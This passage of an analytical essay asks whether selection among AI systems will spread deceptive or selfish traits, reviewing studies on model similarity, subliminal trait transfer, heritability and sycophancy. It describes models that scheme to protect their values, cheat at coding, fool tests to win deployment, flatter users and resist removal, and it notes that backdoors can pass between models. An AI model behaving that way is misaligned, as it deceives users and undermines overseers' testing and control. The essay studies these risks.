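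Companies also copy improvements from rivals, as well as from their own earlier products. A company might copy the planning method that made a reckless agent successful without copying its recklessness. Boudry and Friederich think such borrowing weakens natural selection, though they acknowledge that bacteria exchange genes in a similar way. Borrowing therefore doesn't prove that selection is unimportant, but it does make it harder to predict which traits will be passed on together.

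In Hendrycks's main text, any similarity between one generation of AI systems and the next is enough for heredity. His appendix states stricter conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith's earlier work, which require variation to be passed on "without developmental bias". Developers who retrain successors to be more cautious introduce such a bias. The stricter conditions are sufficient but not necessary for evolution by natural selection, so a population with biased copying may still evolve, but the forecaster then has to measure the bias and compare it with the strength of selection, as in the agent example.

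A fitness landscape represents each possible design as a location and its fitness as the height of the ground there. Where the ground is smooth, small changes in design bring small changes in fitness, so a forecaster can learn about untried designs from similar ones. Where it is rugged, a small change in design may cause a large drop in fitness. Fitness probably varies fairly smoothly among lightly fine-tuned versions of one model when customers compare them by degree. A pass mark makes the landscape rugged. For example, a hospital that accepts only agents that make fewer than one error in a hundred cases gives every order to an agent just inside the limit and none to one just outside. Boudry and Friederich add that AI may advance by large, designed leaps instead of small modifications. A covariance measured among this year's agents is of little use for predicting the fitness of a very different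 design.

Success may also come from something outside the system. A long-legged animal that outruns a predator survives because of its own features, but one that happens to be standing away from a lightning strike survives by luck. Hendrycks reports that Microsoft's monopoly helped Internet Explorer, because some websites required the browser and users could not remove it. Its users eventually left, so a strong owner can delay the effect of a product's own qualities without cancelling it. A company can give its AI assistant a similar advantage by bundling it with software that people already use. Suppose the reckless agents in the example leave 1.2 copies only because their owner has the larger sales force. The covariance is still correctly calculated as 0.05, but the prediction reverses if the sales force moves to the cautious agents.

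Biologists face the same problem with wild birds. Hajduk and colleagues analysed 26 breeding seasons of superb fairy-wrens, small Australian songbirds, and found that heavier nestlings were more likely to survive the weeks after leaving the nest. They found no sign that the genes behind greater weight also improved survival. Weight and survival rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that outside conditions affected both. Godfrey-Smith's stricter conditions rule out such cases by requiring that the trait help cause the covariance. Sales figures alone could not establish this for a trait of AI agents. That would take something closer to an experiment, such as offering customers agents that differ only in how reckless they are.

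*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's further suggestion that reproductive competition, in which one member's success reduces another's, is central to paradigm cases. AI systems compete in this way for a fixed budget or a limited supply of chips. But in a fast-growing market, two rival systems can both multiply, and the less successful one may persist for a long time.

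AI development today is therefore a mixed case, and in several respects a marginal one, although this classification rests more on argument than on measurement. Marginal cases support only weak forecasts because, in each of these respects, the next generation's numbers may differ from the last generation's. This uncertainty weakens a prediction that AI systems will stay docile as much as a prediction that they will become selfish. AI development would be much closer to a paradigm case if agents copied their own weights, altered them slightly each time, and survived only if they could pay for their own computing. A measured advantage for a selfish trait among such agents would be a far better guide to what came next.

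## What is being copied, and how much it varies

The reckless agents in the earlier example were easy to count because every copy was a copy of a whole agent, but real AI systems have layers that people copy separately. Suppose that over one year the developer of a cautious, closed model copies its weights to 40 more servers, and customers start 10,000 agents on them. In the same year, 3,000 people download a reckless open-weight model but start only 500 agents with it. The reckless model has left more copies if we count files of weights, but the cautious one has left twenty times as many if we count agents. The *w* in the Price equation is a number of successors, so the choice of what to count can reverse the sign of the covariance. The claim that selection favours recklessness in this market is neither true nor false until someone specifies what to count.

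### Five things that people copy

| Unit | A copy | A death | A variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same file on another machine | Deletion of the file | A fine-tuned version |
| Design or training recipe | Another model that developers build the same way | Developers stop using it | A recipe with different data, architecture or rewards |
| Prompt or memory file | The same text in another agent or conversation | Deletion of the text | An edited text |
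| Whole agent | Another agent with the same model, text and tools | Shutdown without a restart | An agent with a different model, text or tools |
| Company | A spin-off, or a rival that imitates it | Closure | A company with different practices |

It is harder to show that weights or prompts have died out than that they have been copied. A company that withdraws a model from sale may keep the file and bring it back later, and nobody can confirm that the last copy of an open-weight model has been deleted.

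Training recipes can spread without any weights changing hands. A model can then have several parents, and some of them may belong to competitors.

Companies compete and fail but seldom reproduce, and a company's fate can differ from that of its AI systems. A buyer may keep a bankrupt company's models running, while a thriving company may replace its models every few months. Hendrycks's story about loosening control concerns competition among companies and armies, but his prediction is about agents. To connect the two, he must assume that companies with ruthless agents grow because of those agents and keep using them as they grow.

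The choice of unit can also change a prediction about character. Raymond Douglas, in *Persona Parasitology*, discusses "spiral personas", chatbot characters with a taste for mysticism that spread when users post texts that bring out the same character in other people's chatbots. This is possible because one set of weights can produce many characters, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in an account of how training on human text shapes a model. Douglas argues that the pattern of text is what reproduces, and that the character is more like a symptom of an infection. If so, a character may sincerely want to live peacefully with people even though the text that produces it spreads by exploiting them.

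Because Douglas treats the text as what is copied, he also expects the amount of harm to depend on how the text spreads. A text that spreads through a long private relationship between a user and a chatbot can keep spreading only if the user stays well enough to keep talking, while one that spreads through the training data of future models depends only on the user uploading it. He expects distinct strains to appear, and writes that personas that still look uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. He also acknowledges that strains may not stay distinct because texts mix so freely.

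### Training adjusts one model

Training usually involves a single model, with no population of competing models. The algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, called gradient descent, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the model's error, then moves all the weights slightly in the better direction.

Each adjustment gives the old model exactly one successor, as in Harris's line of programs, so everything the model learns is transmission change in the Price equation.

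People often compare training with evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* opposes a comparison in which gradient descent is an automated search that finds a trained model, much as evolution was one that found the human brain. Even if this comparison helps people think about what a search will find, it gives no evidence about which finished systems will spread.

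Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, objects to selection arguments in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. He argues that AI development selects parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Gradient descent adjusts parameters to reduce errors on training tasks, and researchers keep architectures that learn efficiently and procedures that reliably produce useful models. None of these choices depends on how long a system lasts, whereas an animal's ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce. Drexler adds that many AI products are now loose assemblies of models, perhaps dozens of them, which start up for one task and then stop, so a product may contain no lasting individual whose survival could be selected for.

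In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry applies this to deception. Deceptive wing markings help a moth leave more offspring, so the deception helps spread the moth's genes. Boudry thinks a deployed language model is different, because whether it gets copied doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is too strong, because companies decide which models to release and keep partly by how they behave in tests and with customers. A model that fools a test or flatters a customer may well be copied more.

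*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, contains a good reply to Drexler, though they did not write it as one. They look for the unit of selection inside the model. What they call a "cognitive pattern" is a computation in the model that influences what it does, perhaps only in some situations. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions, strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions. Patterns in one set of weights can therefore take influence from one another, even though there are no rival systems.

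Developers add a second filter when they test a model and decide whether to release it, and this filter can work against the first. Suppose a coding model cares only about reward. Developers can offer it a high reward for doing something harmful and refuse to release it if it accepts. A model that wanted above all to be deployed would decline. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls such a model a "deployment influence seeker". The tests could therefore favour models that want to be deployed, even though no developer intended this. Mallen and Shlegeris add that if many copies of an agent share a memory, selection can also act on the notes in that memory.

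This reply shows that survival pressure could have something to act on, but not that the pressure is strong. Drexler allows, in a note, that reinforcement learning, imitation of people and the pursuit of profit can lead to self-preserving behaviour. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on how people build and use a system. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models probably finish training without learning certain kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Selection inside training can therefore lack variation too, since a pattern that never appears cannot gain influence.

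Their argument is also about what training produces, and it could predict a scheming system even if only one AI system ever existed. Hendrycks's argument is about which systems spread, and theirs supports it only where developers choose among several candidates.

### Agents made of text files

OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, gained many users in early 2026. An OpenClaw agent does its thinking with a language model, often one that a company runs elsewhere. A handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one agent from another by setting out its personality and instructions. Even with its history and to-do lists, an agent's files should usually fit in a megabyte. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up a terabyte, a million times as much. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the agent's files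 take about a second to send and the weights take more than nine days.

If an agent's text is copied but the copy calls a different company's model, it is a faithful copy when the unit of selection is the text, but a variant, perhaps a very different one, when the unit is the whole agent. This matters for forecasting because selection among text files changes only the text. Instructions that make agents better at raising money for their own servers could become common, but the agents' abilities and much of their character would still come from model weights that aren't copied with the text.

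The company that owns the weights can change every agent that depends on them by retraining the model. It can also cut off the agents' access, but anyone who still has the text files can restart the agents on another model.

Variation is as easy as copying at this level. Anyone who can edit a text file can make a new variant or combine parts of two agents, and so can an agent with permission to edit its own files. None of this requires agents to copy themselves, since people can easily copy 50 kilobytes for them.

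### How alike models are

A handful of companies train the most capable models, but many more people modify open-weight ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 2,000 models on one leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. That count is a poor measure of variation if the models behave alike.

Kim and colleagues compared 349 Hugging Face models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models from a Stanford leaderboard on 14,042. Accurate models agree on right answers because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. The average was 42 per cent on the Hugging Face questions, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 13 per cent, and 60 per cent on the Stanford questions, where it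 would give 33 per cent. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

Agreement can easily exceed what random choice would produce, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even students who have never met make the same mistakes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can fall almost to zero when an analyst picks a different baseline, or a different set of models and questions.

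The choice of baseline matters even more for *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. The models' errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, but each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half the answers are yes, and two forecasters give probabilities unrelated to the outcomes or to each other, their errors will still correlate at 0.8 when each set of forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.25.

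Open-ended requests leave more room for models to differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 100 such requests from real conversations with chatbots, for instance to write a motto for a social media page. For the main results, 25 models each answered every request 50 times. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers scored the similarity of pairs on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

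Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In the original answers, they found that pairs expressing different ideas already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained.

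They also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of them compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may only be reflecting human habits. Checking this requires human answers to compare against, which Jiang and colleagues had not collected. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that most of their participants had used a language model.

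*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares how similar answers are among people and among 23 models, across 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from different people, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. Switching models therefore adds variety, but answers from different models are still more alike than answers from different people.

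Prompts can also add variety, though perhaps not very deep variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of their answers nearly tripled, but the effective number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. If agents respond to prompts in a similar way, people could write thousands of personality files and get agents that sound different but do much the same things.

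### Variation in the traits that matter

Metaphors and exam mistakes are a poor measure of how much models vary in deceit. The Price equation depends on variance in the trait in question, and two models might write the same metaphor even if only one of them deceives people. These studies did not measure how much models differ in their willingness to deceive people, resist shutdown or seek power.

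Behaviour of this kind can vary even within one set of weights. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, occasionally schemes to protect its values, and that the values it protects depend on the situation. They also mention an experimental model that cheats at coding tasks but behaves well in conversation. If that model is used for one agent that writes code and another that chats with customers, they count as one variant by weights but two by agent, and only the coding agent cheats.

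Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary a lot, and his best reason is specialisation. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so they will adapt general models to their own purposes and set different side-constraints. The 2,000 models on the leaderboard fit this expectation well, as does the ease of making new agents from text files.

His other reasons are weaker. He calls it an iron law that a group of AI systems is more accurate than a single one, but the size of the gain depends on how much their mistakes differ. If three models are each right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80 per cent when they always make the same errors. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that the real gain is often smaller than independence would imply.

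Hendrycks also argues that a varied population of AI systems is more resilient and will therefore spread more. But a benefit to the whole population doesn't give any one company a reason to build something different. Hendrycks makes a similar point in the paper under the heading "Evolution Is Not for the Good of the Species".

His claim therefore holds up well for prompts, agents and modified open-weight models. It is doubtful for the most capable models, which are few and have much in common. It remains largely untested for dangerous traits.

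Low variation would weaken a selection argument but would not make AI safe. If the leading models share a flaw because they learned from similar data, selection did not make that flaw common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is, which is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. Customers could not select against a flaw that every model shared, because they would have no better model to switch to.

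## Whether traits pass from one AI system to the next

Next year's version of a chatbot will almost certainly resemble this year's. It will know the same languages, probably answer in a similar tone, and make some of the same mistakes. Hendrycks counts any such resemblance as heredity, even in a model that a company trains from scratch. But a selection argument about deceit works only if the successors of deceitful systems are more deceitful than the successors of honest ones. Two generations can be alike in many ways and still differ in how deceitful they are, especially if developers retrain the successor to be honest.

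### How one system can inherit from another

Exact copying passes on every trait of a model, including those nobody has noticed.

Many people fine-tune models with LoRA, a method that saves memory and compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra numbers to add to them. The fine-tuned model should keep most of its parent's behaviour by default. But people fine-tune a model to change something, and a harmful trait may be what they want to change.

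Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make small, cheap models that imitate large ones. The student may pick up the teacher's habits along with its skills, even though no weights pass between them.

Developers also reuse data and code, which can pass on a trait unintentionally. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in the company's own models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent, and the habit grew in later versions. OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of the word. The reward used to train this personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit spread to answers given without the personality. The company later found many uses of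 "goblin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI did not separate the effect of the reused answers from the effect of the reward, so we can't tell how heritable the habit was. Both effects could occur even if customers did not prefer models that mentioned goblins more often. Once the company knew the cause, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI told the model in a prompt to avoid those words.

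Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* predicts that specific habits will be fairly easy to remove, because developers can write training data against them once they notice them. Abstract attitudes and goals might be much harder to change quickly between generations. Deceptiveness could be easy or hard to remove, because developers can easily train against a particular lie but may find it harder to train against a general readiness to mislead people.

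Finally, companies imitate one another. A company that sees a rival profit from an agent with loose rules may loosen the rules of its own agent. It usually won't copy a flaw that nobody noticed in the rival's agent, unless it also trains its own agent on that agent's outputs.

### Families of models on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees from the links between them. One tree starts from an IBM language model and contains 147 models across five generations.

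To compare relatives, the researchers looked only at fine-tuned models. They treated the labels on each model's page, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA, and scored how similar any two models' labels were. Members of a family were much more alike than random pairs, as one would expect, but siblings were more alike than parent and child.

Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, with models resembling their parents more than their siblings. Suppose a parent has ten labels and each child changes two of them at random. Parent and child then share eight labels, but two siblings share about 6.4 on average, because they usually change different ones. If every child instead changes the same two labels in the same way, siblings share all ten labels with each other but only eight with their parent. Laufer and colleagues concluded that change in these families was fast and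 directed.

Individual traits showed the same pattern. The licence changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 links between parent and child, and 84 per cent of those changes fitted a single ordering, mostly from restrictive commercial licences to more permissive ones. Some of these changes may have broken the terms of the parent's licence. The task changed in 23 per cent of links. Children listed fewer languages than their parents, shifted towards English, and had documentation about half as long.

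Laufer and colleagues suggest that markets and developers' habits put pressure on models to change in these directions. If so, the pressure affects what people alter when they derive one model from another, which the Price equation counts as transmission change rather than selection. Software that generates documentation may also explain some of the similarity between siblings. About 30 per cent of derived models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", and people who use the same tool will get similar text.

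The study therefore shows heredity and strong directed change together, but only in labels and documents. It did not test how the models behave, so it cannot show whether deception passes from parent models to their descendants. The data also leave out closed models and unrecorded family ties.

### Traits that pass through strings of numbers

A student model can acquire a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their method. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance with a prompt that tells it to love cats. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, discard any answers that contain words, and fine-tune the student on the rest. When they then ask the student about animals, it often shares the teacher's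 favourite.

The size of the effect varies widely. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5 and found that much depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions on what a model is and how it should behave. With Qwen2.5's default system prompt, a teacher model's preference for wolves raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer. With a prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT, the wolf figure reached 97.9 per cent. The 50.4 per cent figure fell to 12.9 per cent when the researchers tested the same student without the system prompt used in its training. The effect also vanished when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, so they called it a fragile artefact of that method.

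*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions experiments in which capabilities and backdoors passed to student models in the same way as a harmless preference for an animal. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model or already behaved very similarly. The usual explanation is that a teacher's preference for owls slightly shifts which numbers it produces, and that this shift is linked to owls only in a student with a similar internal structure. In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* still argued that the two models must start from the same initial weights.

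*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found otherwise in October. The researchers trained thousands of students from two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted the preference as passed on when a student showed a stronger preference for the teacher's favored animal than every student in a control group did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
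|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference in Pythia. The difference was less clear when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, rather than from the words it produced. A preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer in a Pythia model when they trained all its weights, so the effect does not depend entirely on LoRA.

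### Harmful traits and longer lineages

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied a more worrying trait, the willingness to comply with harmful requests. They increased it in two teacher models, then trained student models only on the teachers' answers to harmless requests. Their transfer ratio divides the rise in the student's unsafe answers by the rise in the teacher's. It is 0 if none of the increase passes to the student and 1 if all of it does.

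The most altered Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 per cent of harmful requests, up from 4. Its student did so for 60 per cent, compared with 6 for a student of the unaltered teacher. The student's increase was therefore 54 points to the teacher's 88, a ratio of 0.61. For Llama-2, an older model from Meta, the ratio at the same setting was 0.32. But a Llama-2 teacher that was unsafe 45 per cent of the time had a student that was unsafe only 5 per cent of the time, a ratio of 0.07. This is a problem for a selection argument in which a harmful trait starts small and builds up, because in Llama-2 the trait hardly passed on until it was extreme. However, the test used only 100 requests, and Qwen2.5 showed no such threshold.

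These experiments cover one generation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on numbers from the one before. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The first students did so in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent, while the untrained model never did in 300 attempts. The losses shrank over time, and from the fifth generation on, each generation kept about 93 per cent of its predecessor's rate.

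When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the model's internal activity still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. A lineage can therefore carry a trait that a behavioural test misses. The 93 per cent figure is probably high. The researchers chose two of their three lineages because the teachers produced plenty of usable data, and nobody was trying to train the trait out.

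Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested seven traits using ordinary text, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a tendency to give harmful advice. When each round started again from the original model, the traits mostly faded or held steady. In one set of 270 trials, they grew in only 12. The traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same weights and rewarded the model for preferring its predecessor's answers to those of the original model. A developer who starts each version from a clean base model is therefore less likely to amplify a bad trait than one who keeps adjusting the last version.

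### Borrowing across lineages

Boudry and Friederich object that borrowing from rivals and redesign from scratch both weaken natural selection. Cumulative selection builds a complex trait in many small steps, each of which has to last long enough for the next to build on it. A redesign from scratch can discard all these steps at once. Borrowing soon gives a successful system's best features to its rivals, so the system loses the advantage that would have helped its other traits spread.

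Bacteria also borrow traits, and they still adapt quickly. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an article about the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, points out that bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes that quite different lineages have already evolved. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the three researchers see similar possibilities in adapters, add-ons like those that LoRA produces, and in merges, which combine the weights of several models.

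The reply works well for traits that can be copied as a unit. A resistance gene does much the same job in a new host as in the old one, so selection can spread the gene even while the lineages around it are mixing. An adapter or a prompt that made agents deceptive could spread in the same way through otherwise unrelated systems. But if deceptiveness comes from a model's training as a whole, a company could not copy it separately from the rest of the model.

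Subliminal learning also complicates the objection. If hidden traits pass mainly between models with a common origin, they may follow lines of descent more closely than the features that companies borrow on purpose. Lineages could then be fairly distinct for accidental traits, even if borrowing mixes them for useful ones.

Hendrycks answers that retention requires only that each generation be similar to the one before. If AI changes beyond recognition in a year, he says, this only means that many generations have passed.

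Hendrycks is right about the minimum similarity that selection needs, but the amount of similarity determines how far selection can take a trait. Suppose selection adds one point of deceptiveness in every generation, and successors keep a fraction *r* of the difference between their parents and a newly built model. Deceptiveness then levels off at *r*/(1 − *r*) points above the new model. It levels off at nine points if successors keep 90 per cent of the difference, one point if they keep half, and a ninth of a point if they keep 10 per cent, although all three cases meet Hendrycks's condition.

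### How to measure the heritability of deceptiveness

None of these experiments measured how heritable deceptiveness is under the training that companies give their products. To measure that, researchers would need a set of models that deceive at different rates. They would produce successors from each using a company's real process, including its safety training, and test parents and successors on the same unfamiliar tasks. Heritability is the slope of the successors' rates against the parents' rates. For example, if parents that deceive in 10 and 30 per cent of tests have successors that deceive in 8 and 14 per cent, the slope is 6/20, or 0.3. The average also falls from 20 to 11 per cent, which is transmission change.

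A company's models may resemble one another because the same people train them on the same data, whatever the earlier model was like. Comparing successive products from different companies would therefore not be enough to show that traits pass from one model to the next. Biologists who study birds deal with a similar problem by moving eggs between nests. AI researchers could retrain earlier models from several companies using one company's process and see whether the differences between them survive.

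Tests would also need several parents of each kind, because chance matters a lot. Vo and colleagues made eight teachers that differed only in their random starting point and mentioned owls equally often, but the usable share of their number sequences ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. The tests should also cover more than one trait. A deceptive parent could have successors that flatter people instead of lying to them, and researchers who tested only for lies would conclude that nothing had been inherited. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses a table that pairs each trait of the teacher with each trait that might appear in the student.

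Rana and Singh want existing checks on AI to include an "evolvability risk assessment", and a measured slope would give that assessment a definite result. But a model that behaves honestly only when it recognises a test would make deceptiveness look less heritable than it is.

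## Which traits make an AI system spread

Deceptiveness could pass reliably from one AI system to the next and still become rarer if deceptive systems lost more customers than they gained. To predict that selection will spread a harmful trait, a forecaster needs evidence that systems with more of the trait tend to be adopted more. That evidence must cover a long enough period to include the customers who leave and the systems that companies withdraw after the harm is discovered.

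### Being useful and appearing useful

Hendrycks thinks four traits may arise repeatedly in successful AI systems: being useful, appearing useful, self-preservation and power-seeking. Appearing useful matters because people who check an answer can reward only what they believe is right, so a system that knows more than they do may get more reward by repeating their mistakes. Self-preservation may arise because a company is more likely to switch off a system it can easily remove than one its daily operations depend on. Power-seeking may arise because a system with more resources and influence can do more for its owner and put more pressure on people to keep it.

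A system that only appears useful can spread until its users notice. They may notice a wrong train time within an hour, but bad investment advice may take years. A system that is hard to remove can stay in use even after they notice. For example, an accounting agent may be hard to replace because it stores a firm's records in a format no competing product can read, whether or not its makers intended this.

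Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that AI systems already try to appear successful at their tasks, mostly through a mix of habits that did well in training. The essay does not treat this as deliberate sabotage. It leaves open whether such systems sell better than systems that admit their failures.

Hendrycks argues that competition has been eroding safety for decades. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, was far more versatile but much harder to understand, and later language models acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. This history shows that people will give up transparency for performance. But a system can be hard to understand without being selfish, and opacity spread as a side effect of a better method.

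### Training models to win approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes language models less honest. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Both were instructed to stay truthful.

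Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each person read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, commented on them and chose one. One training method fine-tuned the model on the messages that the majority preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The researchers then had the trained models compete against the untrained ones on 1,024 new items in each setting, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for several kinds of harm.

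These results are for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that training had not changed the model's popularity.

| Setting and harm | Model | Win rate after training | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
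| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | Llama | 52.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

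The abstract makes the effects sound larger. It reports a 7.5 per cent boost in social media engagement alongside 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The first figure is the number of percentage points by which Qwen's win rate exceeded 50 per cent, and the second is the relative increase in Qwen's disinformation, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation from Qwen. For sales, it pairs a 6.3-point gain with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, both from Llama but from different training methods.

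The experiment shows that training on approval can make a model less truthful even when its instructions forbid this. It is much less clear whether the untruths won the approval. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6 per cent of the trained Llama model's sales pitches. The model's win rate was 55.9 per cent, and even if the flagged pitches had won every comparison, they would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 points above 50. The rest of the gain came from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag, though some of these may have contained vague puffery such as "high-quality materials".

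In other results, too, dishonesty and success did not rise together. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, while its win rate barely moved from 50 per cent. Llama's social media posts became more popular as their disinformation fell. In one of El and Zou's examples, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, a change that seems unlikely to have attracted readers. El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and harm in eight of ten combinations of model and harm, but they trained each model in only two ways, so each correlation rests on very few data points. Comparing the win rates of flagged and unflagged messages would be a more direct test.

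The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by facts such as age, education and income instead of by biographies. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation rose by 18 per cent and populist rhetoric by 19 per cent. Disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6 per cent.

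Real people took part only in the sales setting. They preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, very close to the simulated result. Simulated audiences can therefore predict quite well which pitch people will like at first sight, but not what buyers will do when a watch case sold as silicone turns out to be made of something else. The simulation doesn't include returns, angry reviews or lawsuits, although American law prohibits deceptive sales practices. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to catch and punish fabrications.

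This limitation would matter less if people left their shopping to AI agents, because the real audience would then also be language models. Companies can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election material, OpenAI's service rejected the job, but they found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

### The appeal of flattery

There is better evidence about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected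 from random choice. The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say that the version they picked had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

All three versions ran on the same underlying model, so this comparison comes close to varying one trait and holding the rest fixed. The preference also seems to last beyond one conversation. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic version consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and felt increasingly understood. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups, but the researchers paid a bonus for finishing, so this is weak evidence about whether paying customers would stay.

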